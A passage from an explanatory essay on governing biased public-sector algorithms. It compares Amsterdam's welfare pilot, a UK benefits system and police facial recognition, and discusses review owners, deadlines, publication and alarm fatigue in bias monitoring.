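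Officials judged it reasonable and proportionate to keep using the system, partly because a person makes the final decision on each claim. This safeguard protects claimants from an automatic refusal, but not from the delay and worry of a needless check. The department had not yet analysed race or sex, and it withheld details of which groups fared worse, so outsiders could not judge whether its conclusion was sound.

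### What gives a trigger force

Someone measured a disparity in all three cases, but only Amsterdam stopped using its system. Its decision was also the easiest, because a city can abandon a small pilot with little disruption, whereas every British force uses the police database. Three cases cannot prove what makes a trigger effective, but they do show that one can fail even after someone measures a disparity.

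A review needs a named owner who can stop the system and whose own targets don't depend on it. Groot Wassink could overrule the project team. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which included benefits recipients, had no such power, and the city went ahead with the pilot after the council called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. In the police case, the Home Office supplied the algorithm, the chiefs' council ordered the threshold change, and the forces that wanted more leads got it reversed. A single force could act faster on its own system. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

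Without a deadline, a temporary decision can last for years. Parallel Parliament's *Police* records that ministers first heard of the police software's bias in October 2024. The test report came out 14 months later, in December 2025. At 25,000 searches a month, that gap covers about 350,000 searches. A rule could keep the safer setting in force until the owner signs a written reason for lifting it and sets a date for the next review, so that delay no longer favours the people who want to carry on as before.

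Publication gives the owner a reason to act. Groot Wassink expected criticism from other parties if the pilot continued. The police had less reason to expect criticism, because even the data protection regulator, the ICO, did not know about the problem. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner expressed disappointment that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

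Published records need to be kept up to date. *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the national Algorithm Register, marks the tool as out of use but still presents the favourable bias analysis from before the pilot and omits the pilot's findings.

### When alarms become routine

A reasonable objection is that staff will start to ignore frequent alarms. Suppose an office monitors 40 groups, each with 50 cases a month, using the most sensitive rule in the earlier comparison. It would get about 38 false alarms in two years. If one harmful change also set off an alarm in that time, only one of the 39 alarms would be real, and staff who had already closed 20 false ones might close it too. With CUSUM, the office would get about eight false alarms over the same period.

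A stricter rule helps, but it delays the discovery of real harm. The office can also reduce the work each alarm requires by combining alarms from overlapping groups into one case and giving one person two days to check the data and reread a few files. A full review would follow only if that check finds no harmless explanation. Alarms about severe harm, such as lost income, should go straight to someone who can stop the system.

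The office should record why it closed each alarm and how many alarms led to action. If almost none did, it has reason to change the rule, but it should base the change on evidence that the alarms were false. The number of police leads lost under a safer threshold did not show this. To test whether staff still pay attention, the office can occasionally add a known fault to a copy of the monitoring data, as Debelak did with the census predictions, and see whether anyone investigates.
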